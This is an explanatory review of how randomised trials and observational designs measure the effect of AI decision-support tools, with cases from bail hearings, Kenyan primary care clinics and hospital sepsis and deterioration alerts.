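### Human alone, human with AI, and AI alone

A commissioner can make a *false negative* error, by giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, or a *false positive* error, by requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved on a signature bond. Only the false negatives are visible, because nobody can see how a person held on bail would have behaved if released. Some people in Dane County paid their bail and went home, but their conduct doesn't reveal what they would have done on a signature bond. This is the *selective-labels problem*, in which the decision determines which outcomes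 anyone can observe.

Randomisation partly separates the effect of the AI system from the effect of the human process around it. The table shows Imai and colleagues' counts for new criminal activity as shares of all hearings in each arm.

| | Without score | With score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime (false negative) | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 |
| Signature bond, no new crime (correct) | 52.4% | 53.1% | +0.7 |
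| Cash bail, would have behaved (false positive) | Unknown | Unknown | −0.7 |

The last change, in false positives, can be calculated even though both of its percentages are missing. Because people were assigned to the two arms at random, the share who would behave on a signature bond is the same in both, apart from chance differences. If that share is 60%, false positives are 60 − 52.4 = 7.6% without the score and 60 − 53.1 = 6.9% with it. If it is 70%, they are 17.6% and 16.9%. Either way, false positives are 0.7 percentage points lower with the score.

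The combined rate of the two kinds of mistake was 1.7 points lower with the score, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 points lower to 6 points higher. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement, using a slightly updated version of the data. Their general measure is the false-negative share plus ℓ times the false-positive share, where ℓ is how bad an unnecessary cash bail is relative to a missed crime.

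The AI alone is harder to judge because the PSA never decided a case by itself. We can work out part of the comparison with the commissioner:

- Where the PSA and the commissioner agreed, they were right or wrong together, so these cases do not affect the difference between them.
- Where the PSA recommended cash bail and the commissioner granted a signature bond, the person's later conduct shows which was right.
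- Where the PSA recommended a signature bond and the commissioner required cash bail, nobody knows.

This last group made up 7.4% of the hearings with the score. For each person in it, one side was wrong and the other was right, so the difference between their mistake counts shifts by two depending on which side was wrong. The data therefore only limit the difference in error rates to a range, here at most about 15 percentage points wide. Researchers can narrow the range by using more information about each case.

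Despite this uncertainty, Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the PSA alone would require cash bail unnecessarily more often than the commissioner did. They prefer the commissioner's decisions whenever an unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a missed violent crime. Llama 3, a now outdated language model, was also harsher than the commissioner when given the same facts. But some of the PSA's harshness may come from the formula's threshold for cash bail, which a county could move without changing the scores. The analysis also judges each decision by how the person would behave on a signature bond, so it doesn't account for whether cash bail would have prevented any bad outcome.

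### Following, overriding and ignoring

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) sorts decisions into four classes by what the person would do with the output hidden and with it shown, to distinguish decisions the output changed from decisions that would have matched it anyway.

| Class | Output hidden | Output shown |
|---|---|---|
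| Always aligned | Agrees | Agrees |
| Yielding | Disagrees | Agrees |
| Never aligned | Disagrees | Disagrees |
| Contrarian | Agrees | Disagrees |

Nobody can observe both columns for the same case, but a trial can estimate the shares if we assume that no decisions are contrarian. In Dane County, commissioners agreed with the PSA's recommendation in 69.9% of hearings when they had not seen it and 75.5% when they had. So about 70% of decisions were always aligned, 5.6% were yielding and 24.5% were never aligned. An administrator who looked only at the hearings where commissioners saw the recommendation would find 75.5% agreement and might greatly overestimate the recommendation's influence.

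Under the same assumption, the effect on outcomes in the cases where people yield to the model is the overall effect divided by the share of such cases. Economists call this an *instrumental-variable* estimate. It can show whether people yield in the right cases, but dividing by 0.056 makes the margin of error 18 times as wide. The estimate also requires that the model's output affect outcomes only through the recorded decision. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, point out that this condition fails when a recommendation changes the effort or timing of an action. For example, a ward alert might bring a doctor to a patient half an hour sooner without changing her decision to visit.

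McLaughlin and Spiess also allow the model to make no recommendation. People can ignore the model, comply with it, defy it, or change their decision whenever it makes a recommendation, regardless of what it recommends. These responses depend on the whole model. A recommendation to hire someone means little if the model recommends hiring everyone, so a manager who complies with one model may ignore the same recommendation from another.

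Overriding the model can be the right decision, since the person may have information that the model lacks. Ben-Michael and colleagues checked whether the PSA made commissioners better at choosing when to overrule it, and found no clear improvement.

### Randomising cases, clinicians or sites

The Los Angeles and Dane County trials and the Copenhagen trial of emergency calls all randomised cases. This is efficient because the same people work in both arms, so differences in skill largely cancel out. But it can cause *contamination*, where the intervention also affects the comparison group. A nurse who learns from the alerts that fast breathing is an early warning sign will also notice it in patients whose alerts the trial hides. If this helps those patients, the trial will underestimate the alerts' benefit.

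| Unit | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Compares the same staff with and without the output | Staff carry lessons and habits between arms |
| Clinician | Keeps one person's habits within one arm | Colleagues talk and share beds and equipment |
| Site | Contains most of the leakage | Few units, so a much larger trial |

The two arms can also affect each other through shared resources. If alerts send more patients to intensive care, fewer beds remain for patients in the other arm, and the model looks better than it is. Randomising whole hospitals prevents most of this, but patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each adds less information. With 500 patients per hospital and 1% of the variation in outcomes lying between hospitals, the trial needs about 1 + 499 × 0.01 ≈ 6 times as many patients as one that randomises individual patients. A hospital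 that refuses to hide alerts at random may still be able to compare patients just above and just below the alert threshold.

In Wang and Baiocchi's review of 274 trials of algorithmic assistance, 189 trials randomised the people making decisions, 52 randomised cases and 11 randomised groups of people. Three-quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used written scenarios, so staff did not compete for beds.

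### How effects change with use

Staff may respond differently to the hundredth alert than to the first. They may learn when the model is wrong, follow it without thinking, or stop reading the alerts. Only 51 of the 274 trials examined whether repeated exposure changed the effect, although every trial exposed some people more than once.

Suppose that radiologists have been using a model for six months. Those who have never seen it read 80% of scans correctly, and those who see it for the first time today read 86% correctly. Those who have used it throughout get 83% right with it, and 78% if the hospital switches it off today. Wang and Baiocchi's four effects, in percentage points, are then:

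| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against never used | 86 − 80 = +6 |
| Habituation | Long use against first use | 83 − 86 = −3 |
| Global | Long use against never used | 83 − 80 = +3 |
| Skilling | Long use then removal against never used | 78 − 80 = −2 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and habituation. A positive immediate effect with negative habituation suggests that the hospital should retrain staff or show the output less often. The opposite pattern suggests that staff should practice with the model before using it on real patients.

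A trial that randomised scans among the experienced radiologists would compare 83% with 78% and report a benefit of 5 points. The hospital gained only 3, because the model had also made its radiologists worse without it. (In practice the figures would differ somewhat, since the radiologists in such a trial would see the output for only some of their scans.)

Partial exposure can also bias the result in the other direction. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people grow more likely to agree with an algorithm as they use it. If a trial randomises cases, the error in the estimated global effect approaches −(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β as the trial gets longer. Here p is the share of cases with the output shown, μ is the algorithm's accuracy, and β is the rise in the probability of agreement after constant exposure. With p = 0.5, μ = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the trial understates the benefit by 8 points. Greater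 reliance improves decisions because the algorithm is usually right. People who see the output in half of cases develop only half of that extra reliance, so the trial misses part of the improvement. If people instead grow tired of an accurate algorithm, the trial overstates the benefit.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* trial as a remedy. Some decision-makers always have the model's output, some never do, and the rest either start or stop having it at staggered times. This design separates all four effects. In their simulations of growing reliance, it needed at least about 175 decision-makers when β was 0.2, and about 3,700 when β was 0.05, to estimate the global effect more accurately than a trial that randomises cases. The median trial in their review had 89 decision-makers.

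### Swapping models and reusing trial data

Organisations that already use a model often need to know whether to replace it. They can give some staff the old model's output and others the new one's, keeping everything else the same. McLaughlin and Spiess compared several algorithms this way in an online experiment, where each participant used one of them to make 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. Participants did best with an algorithm built on the assumption that people follow advice mainly when they are unsure, outperforming both unassisted people and the best algorithm working alone. They did worse with an algorithm designed to make the best decisions by itself.

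Developers update models faster than hospitals can run trials. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) shows how a trial of one model can provide evidence about its successor. Suppose the invented hospital ran a trial comparing no alerts with alerts at a 10% risk score, and now wants to raise the threshold to 20%. Patients who score between 10% and 20% would no longer trigger alerts, and the no-alert arm shows how such patients fare without them. Patients above 20% had alerts in the trial and would still have them. If nurses trust the new alerts more because fewer are false, these patients might do better than those in the trial. Chen and Oberst assume they would do no worse, so the old data give a minimum estimate of the new threshold's benefit.

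We can't estimate the effect of lowering the threshold to 5% without further assumptions, because patients between 5% and 10% did not have alerts in either arm. If they make up 4% of all patients, and we assume nothing about how they would respond, the range of possible death rates is at least 40 per 1,000 wide, compared with 12 per 1,000 for the model's whole effect on fully staffed wards. Including an arm that alerts for every patient would technically provide the missing data, but nurses would soon ignore those alerts, so we would learn little about a sensible model.

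Chen and Oberst also assume that a patient with no alert receives the same care as if the hospital had no model. The assumption would fail if nurses took the lack of an alert as a sign that the patient was safe. They recommend trialling several reasonable models at once, partly so that researchers can check such assumptions. For example, if the assumption holds, patients for whom neither of two models would issue an alert should fare equally well under either.

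When a model is replaced, the more accurate of two successors can lead to worse survival. In one simulation, about 48% of patients survive with a new model that predicts disease with 62.5% accuracy, while about 71% survive with one that is 47.5% accurate. The more accurate model alerts doctors to the most obvious cases, which they are already watching, and misses many of the patients whom an alert would help.

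*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes recruiting mainly patients whom only the new model flags and reusing old trial results for patients whom both the new and old models flag. The saving depends on how much the two groups of flagged patients overlap. In one sepsis comparison, an older model also flagged 64.8% of the patients whom a new model ranked in the top 5% for risk. The overlap was 2.5% in one breast cancer comparison, where the older model had learned to predict breast density instead of cancer. In simulated screening trials, reuse cut recruitment by 46.6% and saved more than $2.8 million.

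This method needs stronger assumptions than Chen and Oberst's. The patients, outcomes and treatments must be comparable across the trials, and clinicians must follow the recommendation whichever model makes it. The last condition may hold in a screening programme that automatically books a scan for everyone a model flags. It would fail in Dane County, where commissioners who were given the recommendation still departed from it in about a quarter of hearings.

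### A result for one process

The invented hospital's figure of 12 lives applied only to fully staffed wards, and the results of real trials likewise apply only to the process in which they were measured. This is also true of null results. Dane County's score might have more effect in a place where release conditions changed behaviour more.

The human process in a trial includes steps that the researchers added or that readers may overlook. In Los Angeles, sonographers assessed every scan before randomisation, and the researchers excluded 274 that were too poor to trace, so even the scans in the AI arm had passed a human check. Because the AI saved sonographers about two minutes of tracing per scan, a hospital might want to remove them from the work altogether. The AI would then receive the poor scans too, and the trial did not test how well it would handle them or whether the cardiologists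 would catch its mistakes.

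## Trials that change how staff use the same model

Researchers measure the effect of the process by keeping the model the same and changing what staff must do with its output, how the output is shown to them, or who checks whether they act on it. Few trials change only the process. The most detailed evidence comes from Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, which tested almost the same AI tool twice in 2025 with different arrangements for its use.

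Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Each time the officer finishes a section of the record, a tool called AI Consult sends her notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that is now outdated. She then sees a green tick, a yellow bell that she can ignore, or a red pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she can leave her decision unchanged. In an earlier version, officers had to click a button to get advice, and they used it in about 60% of visits. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), a review of that version, found that officers fully corrected a risk in their first notes in 8.0% of encounters.

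### The 2025 rollout

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the rollout of the new version in 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda randomly chose half the officers in each clinic to receive it. After some departures, 57 officers had the tool and 49 did not. The paper reports 39,849 visits, but the counts in its tables add up to 39,579. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

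Penda ran AI Consult in shadow mode for officers without the tool, so the model reviewed their notes but they did not see its output. This gave both groups a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's final verdict on some part of the notes was still red. Without shadow mode, managers would have known that officers with the tool left more than a third of visits in red at first, but not that officers who never saw an alert did about as well. The drawback was that shadow mode hid warnings from the officers treating the patients. When a young adult with chest pain died after a visit in the comparison group, the log contained several red alerts that the officer could not see.

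In the first month, officers with the tool received training but no further encouragement. On 1 March, Penda began "active deployment". Respected colleagues coached officers at each clinic, and managers tracked how each officer responded to alerts. Penda told each officer in the AI group their left-in-red rate and which tenth of their peers they ranked in, and praised those who did well.

| | First month | Coaching period |
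|---|---|---|
| Left in red, with AI Consult | 35–40% at the start | Fell to 20% |
| Left in red, without it | 35–40% at the start | About 40% |
| Reduction in diagnostic errors | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Reduction in treatment errors | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The reductions are relative and compare officers with and without the tool in the same period, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. They are based on ratings by 108 physicians, who reviewed the notes of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit belonged to. In the coaching period, officers with the tool made diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits, compared with 35% for those without it, and treatment errors in about 49%, compared with 57%. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that such high starting rates and an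 unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the benefit. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

### What the coaching can explain

Korom and colleagues take the larger reductions after 1 March as evidence that active deployment works. Their comparison is better than a simple before-and-after study because a change in season or case mix would affect both groups and largely cancel out. But coaching was only one of several changes that affected the AI group alone, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. During the first month Penda also rewrote the prompts and repaired slow software, so replies came back in under three seconds on average. Early on, red alerts did not always appear on the screen. By March, officers also had a month's practice with the system. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health*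 (2025) attributes many of the ignored alerts to officers who did not yet understand why the alerts mattered, but an officer also can't act on an alert that arrives after her patient has gone to the pharmacy.

Chance could also explain part of the improvement. If the tool's effect had not changed between the two periods, the published intervals imply that a gap at least this large would still arise about 7% of the time for treatment errors and 18% of the time for diagnostic errors. Allowing for similarities among one officer's visits would probably raise both figures. The fall in the left-in-red rate is much clearer, so officers certainly began to respond to the alerts, but it is less certain how many additional errors this prevented.

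Penda coached only the AI group in the use of alerts, so no group received coaching without AI. The 16% and 13% reductions therefore reflect the combined effect of the AI and the coaching. Some of the coaching could have helped officers who had no AI. For example, coaches told officers to write their notes during the visit instead of afterwards, and clinical leaders discussed real cases in which an officer had nearly missed something. Officers who know that managers review their results may also take more care.

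Penda could have tested coaching without alerts. It already had shadow left-in-red rates for the officers without the tool, so managers could have coached and ranked half of them without showing them any alerts. The estimates would have been rough, with about 26 officers in each of four groups, but they would have separated the effect of the coaching from that of the alerts.

Penda's history suggests that the missing cell matters. In 2019 and 2020, Penda built decision trees into its electronic records to remind officers of the guidelines for common conditions. Within a year, adherence rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%. Korom and colleagues credit the reminders together with "concurrent quality improvement efforts". There was no comparison group, so nobody can say how much each contributed. But simple, rule-based reminders and good management together achieved a large gain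 before Penda had any language model.

The left-in-red rate is also a risky target. An officer may be able to turn a red alert yellow by adding a sentence to her notes, without changing the patient's care. Notes in the AI group grew from about 500 characters to 600, and the physicians who counted errors saw only the notes. When GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, rated the visits instead, its ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that officers may have learned to write notes that a language model rates highly. Still, physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the treatment plan stayed red and 34% of those where it ended green, so the colours are related to errors that physicians recognise.

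Officers with the tool also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes per visit against 13.0 for those without it. The extra time probably explains part of the reduction in errors. A clinic with a longer queue might not be able to spare that time, and would then benefit less from the same model.

### The 2026 trial

The 2025 study found no significant difference in how patients felt eight days later, but about 60% of them had no follow-up data. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed patients more closely in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 officers at all 16 clinics to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Unlike in the earlier study, officers had no extra incentives to use the tool. The main outcome was *treatment failure* within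 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. These raw counts give an *odds ratio* of about 1.08, but the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 means that failure was less likely with the tool. Public accounts differ too: University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the rates as 2.2% against 2.0%, while Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant.

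The reversal probably comes from differences between clinics. The raw figures pool all the patients, while the adjusted analysis takes account of which clinic and which officer each patient saw. The two groups were spread very unevenly. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others, and the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If the AI group had more patients at clinics where treatment fails more often, its overall rate could be higher even if the tool helped everywhere. Invented numbers for two clinics show how:

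| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 24 of 800 fail (3.0%) | 8 of 200 fail (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 1 of 200 fails (0.5%) | 8 of 800 fail (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 25 of 1,000 fail (2.5%) | 16 of 1,000 fail (1.6%) |

This kind of reversal is called *Simpson's paradox*. The adjusted figure is the better guide to the tool's effect because the tool didn't cause some clinics to have sicker patients. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool did better in 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. Overall, they estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

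The tool had a clearer effect on the notes. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed 180 of those 918 fully (20%), followed 532 partly (58%) and did not follow 206 (22%). The physicians thought the officer's response to the alert was justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases.

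### Why better notes did not clearly reduce failures

The model may have little effect on patients even when its advice is sound and officers follow it. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public that an alert led her to find a probable heart defect in a baby she would otherwise have sent home, but she finds the advice helpful only about half the time. The notes may have improved more than the treatment. Among patients with a high fever, 76% received antibiotics in the AI group and 79% in the other group, and the trial found no clear difference in how often officers used antibiotics correctly.

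Judging decisions against the patient's actual condition instead of the notes would help. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. Clinic physicians assessed both versions without knowing which was which, and the researchers also used laboratory tests. This design can detect better decisions even when bad outcomes are rare. However, a worker who knows feedback is coming may take less care over her first draft, which would make the model look more useful than it is.

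Weak uptake could also explain the result. If partly following an alert brings half its benefit, officers obtained about half of what the sound alerts offered, and full uptake might have prevented ten failures per 1,000 instead of five. To test this, Penda could give every officer the tool and randomly choose half of them for coaching. Coaching should reduce treatment failures if uptake is the problem, but if the advice itself is weak, officers will follow more alerts and their patients will do no better. Comparing officers who follow alerts with those who ignore them would not separate these explanations, because conscientious officers may get better results anyway.

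The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit, because treatment rarely fails. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Under their assumptions about clustering, detecting a 23% reduction would take roughly 40,000 to 50,000 patients. They estimated that rarer events, such as hospital admission and death, would require more than 100,000, and their co-author Bilal Mateen told Michigan Public the figure was about 139,000. Alastair Denniston, another co-author, notes in the University of Birmingham announcement that many common conditions get better by themselves, so even much better reasoning may barely change outcomes. A larger trial would measure the effect more precisely, but if the effect was small, it would not show why.

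Fourteen days is too short to see the benefit of treating high blood pressure or diabetes. But a tool that prevents strokes years later should lead to more diagnoses and prescriptions straight away. Officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they assessed with the tool, compared with 5.5% without it. They started treatment in 17% of those new cases with the tool and 24% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results give no reason to expect a large delayed benefit, at least for blood pressure.

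Finally, many officers in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult before. The trial began four days after the 2025 rollout ended, in the same network and with about the same number of officers. During that rollout, the share of visits in which the model's first verdict was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool and stayed at 45–50% among the others. This suggests officers with the tool learned to avoid common mistakes before any alert appeared. If those who later joined the comparison group kept these habits, the trial would have underestimated the tool's benefit.

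Penda may already have the data to check whether earlier exposure to the tool helped. Both studies assigned the tool at random, so officers who took part in both fall into four groups: those who had it both times, only the first time, only the second time, or never. If earlier exposure helped, officers who had the tool only the first time should have had fewer treatment failures than those who never had it. The groups would be small, and everyone might have used the 2024 version, so only a large difference would be detectable.

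Comparing the two Penda studies does not isolate the effect of coaching. The first included coaching and the second added no incentives, but the studies also differed in their outcomes, dates, the release of GPT-4o they used and the officers' experience, and nobody assigned the coaching at random.

### Who gives the first opinion

A simpler process change is to switch who answers first, the human or the AI. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 kinds of abnormality in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's findings together with the X-ray. The other eight had to record their own answers before seeing the AI's findings and could then revise them.

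When the AI flagged an abnormality, radiologists who saw the flag from the start agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing it. Those who answered first revised only 5% of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed, so people seem reluctant to change an answer once they have committed to it. Overall accuracy was almost the same in the two groups (91% and 90%), and both did worse than the AI alone (94%).

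Although the totals are similar, the effect of seeing the AI first depended on whether the AI was right. On the abnormalities that experts usually agree about, it raised accuracy from 94% to 96% when the AI was right and lowered it from 66% to 62% when the AI was wrong. Taken at face value, these figures mean that showing the AI first improves accuracy overall if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, because the loss is twice the gain. This threshold is very rough because there were so few radiologists. But a hospital can't choose the better order without knowing how often its model is wrong, and the better order may be different if the model changes.

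Everett, Bunning and colleagues ran a similar comparison in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They gave 70 doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with the doctor's. Doctors scored 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when they answered first. The difference was 3.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), so either order might be better. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

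Both scores beat the 75% that doctors achieved without AI, but that baseline comes from the first answers of the doctors who answered before seeing the AI. Their rise from 75% to 82% therefore includes any gain from simply looking at the case again. A third group that reconsidered its answers without AI would have shown how large that gain was.

Changing the order also changed the model's output. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI tended to repeat them despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first and 3% of the time when the AI did. The difference between the groups was therefore not purely an effect of process, even though both used the same model. Researchers could keep the doctor's answer from influencing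 the AI by having the AI answer before it receives the doctor's, and hiding the AI's answer until the doctor has finished.

### Prompts and nudges around one model

Cancer clinics in Pennsylvania have come closest to a full two-by-two trial of the process around one prediction model. The model estimates a patient's risk of dying within 180 days, so that staff can talk with those at high risk about their wishes for care. In *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (2024), Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues studied 4,450 patients with an estimated risk of at least 10%. Every clinician received text messages naming these patients. The researchers randomly assigned some clinical teams to also receive a weekly comparison with colleagues, and some patients to receive a short questionnaire to prepare them for the conversation.

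| Share of patients with a recorded conversation | No patient questionnaire | Patient questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison with colleagues | 11.2% | 11.5% |
| Comparison with colleagues | 11.5% | 14.1% |

Neither addition did much alone, but together they added 2.9 percentage points. Subtracting their separate effects leaves an interaction of 2.3 points. This could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.5 to 6 even before allowing for similarities within teams. Takvorian and colleagues report a stronger interaction in an analysis of how soon conversations took place, but it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). They split that analysis at day 50 because the groups had diverged by then, and choosing a split point that way tends to favour a positive result.

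Comparing clinicians with their colleagues achieved almost nothing by itself here. Penda did much the same thing when it ranked its officers. Its ranking may have worked better because it came with coaching, or the software repairs may explain more of the improvement.

All four Pennsylvania groups used the model, so the trial cannot measure the model effect. An earlier trial at the same cancer centre, *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, found that the rate of conversations with high-risk patients rose from 3.4% to 13.5% when clinicians received the predictions together with nudges. This increase is a package effect, and reminders about patients picked by a simple rule, such as everyone whose cancer has spread, might have worked as well. Neither trial included a group that received reminders based on such a rule.

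The way an alert appears can greatly affect how often staff act on it. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* compared two displays of the same risk model's output. Clinicians decided to screen patients for suicide risk 18 times as often when the alert interrupted their work as when it did not. A hospital that had tried only the non-interrupting alert might have concluded that the model was useless. With the interrupting alert, clinicians documented an assessment in 22% of encounters, compared with 8% in the same clinics a year earlier, but this comparison, unlike the first, was not randomised.

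When a trial only displays a model's estimates, without alerting staff to them, its result is hard to interpret because staff may not look. *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* compared 36 transplant patients whose doctors could look up a model's estimate of the risk that the new kidney would fail within a year with 40 whose doctors could not. In the first group, 39% of patients reported discussing what they would do if the kidney failed, compared with 40% in the second. Feedback from users afterwards suggested that few doctors had looked at the estimates regularly, so the trial shows little about what would happen if they did.

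Including groups with and without prompts avoids this problem. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* describes a planned primary care trial in which some clinicians will get only an unobtrusive flag on patients whom a model considers likely to overdose on opioids. Others will get the same flag plus prompts to make an active choice or justify their decision. Comparing these two groups will measure the process effect with the model present. If the flag alone does nothing and the prompts reduce overdoses, the health system will have reason to keep its model and change how staff use it.

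## Hospital alerts: evidence from rollouts, thresholds and time trends

Most hospitals launch an alert without a randomised trial. To estimate what would have happened without the alert, researchers can use data from before the launch, from patients who scored just below the alert threshold, or from sites that didn't have the alert yet. Each comparison depends on an assumption that researchers can only partly check.

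### Forecasting from the hospital's own past

An *interrupted time series* uses the months before a launch to forecast the months after it. The simplest version fits a straight line to the earlier death rates and extends it, and more elaborate versions allow for season and case mix. The estimated benefit is:

deaths prevented = forecast deaths − observed deaths

The method assumes that the earlier pattern would have continued without the alert. It can allow for a death rate that was already falling, which a simple before-and-after comparison cannot. It can't remove the effect of another change that began in the same month as the alert.

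*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) used this method to evaluate COMPOSER at two emergency departments in San Diego. COMPOSER is a neural network that predicts whether a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within four hours. From 7 December 2022, nurses saw an alert when they opened a high-risk patient's chart. They could reply that they suspected no infection, that treatment was under way, or that they would notify a doctor at once.

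| | Deaths in hospital among patients with sepsis |
|---|---|
| Before launch (705 days) | 10.3% |
| Forecast for the 145 days after launch | 11.4% (9.8 to 13.0) |
| Observed in those 145 days | 9.5% |

The reported effect is 1.9 percentage points, or 22 lives. The death rate actually fell by only 0.8 points. The other 1.1 points come from a rise that the statistical model forecast but that did not happen.

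Some rise was plausible, because the months after launch ran from December to April and patients with sepsis tend to do worse in winter. But the earlier data covered only one whole winter and part of another, both during the Covid pandemic, so there was little data for estimating a seasonal pattern. Without the forecast, the evidence is weak, because the raw difference of 0.8 points has a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 points worse to 2.7 points better.

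The forecast's margin of error also looks too small. With 1,152 patients after launch, chance alone can move an 11.4% death rate by about 1.8 points either way. The published margin is only 1.6 points, even though it should also cover uncertainty about the trend. A slightly wider margin would include the observed 9.5%.

Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, a "safety net" hospital, which treats many poor and uninsured patients. Both hospitals used the same model, so a real difference between them would have to come from the patients or the process. The difference could also be due to chance, since splitting the data leaves few deaths at each site. Staff at both hospitals became more likely to complete the recommended set of tests, antibiotics and fluids, and the overall completion rate rose from 48.3% to 53.4%.

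Because both departments launched together, the study had no comparison group from the same months. Boussina and colleagues report that no other quality-improvement project was under way, but the launch itself took about six months of preparation. A team surveyed nurses, ran teaching sessions and redesigned the alert, while doctors reviewed the model's output in shadow mode. All of this fell in the "before" period. If the teaching helped patients straight away, it lowered the baseline and hid part of the package's benefit. If it only began to help when the alerts appeared, its benefit is included in the 1.9 points. Either way, the study estimates the effect of the whole package.

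Boussina and colleagues suggest that faster antibiotics explain the lives saved. For a typical 80-year-old man, they estimate that antibiotics came 7.7 hours after arrival if the nurse said she would notify a doctor, and 14.5 hours if she suspected no infection. This comparison is weak evidence about the alert's effect, because nurses presumably notify doctors about the patients who most clearly have an infection, and those patients would get antibiotics sooner even without the alert.

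### Comparing patients on either side of a threshold

An alert that fires at a fixed score creates another comparison. A patient who scores 64 is almost as ill as one who scores 66, but only the second triggers the alert. A *regression discontinuity* design fits one line to outcomes below the threshold and another to outcomes above it, and measures the gap where they meet:

effect = outcome just above the threshold − outcome just below it

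The main assumption is that risk would rise smoothly through the threshold without the alert. This would fail if staff could raise scores past the threshold for patients they were worried about, or if something besides the alert also changed at that score.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) applied this to four general medical units at Stanford Hospital. The units used the Epic Deterioration Index, a model built into Epic's hospital record-keeping software. Every 15 minutes, it combines 31 measurements into a score from 0 to 100. When a patient's score reached 65, the nurse and the doctor both received an alert to hold a "huddle", a short meeting with a checklist about why the patient might be getting worse and what to do next. The alert did not require any particular treatment.

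The main outcome was an *escalation*, defined as a call to the rapid response team (staff who rush to deteriorating patients), a transfer to intensive care, or a cardiac arrest. Among 963 patients whose highest score was within seven points of the threshold of 65, escalations were 10.4 percentage points less common just above the threshold than just below it (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). Gallo and colleagues repeated the analysis as a placebo test on patients whose scores the software had calculated but not shown to anyone. In that group, escalations were 2.7 points more common just above the threshold (confidence interval −3.7 to 9.1), so escalations do not seem to fall at 65 when no alert fires. Age and other illnesses did not jump at the threshold either.

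The result is still fragile, because the interval contained zero when the researchers included patients more than nine points from the threshold. They also had to use each patient's highest score, which the alert could have affected by prompting treatment that stopped the score from rising. They argue that this would hide a benefit rather than create a false one, and they found no sign of patients bunching just above 65.

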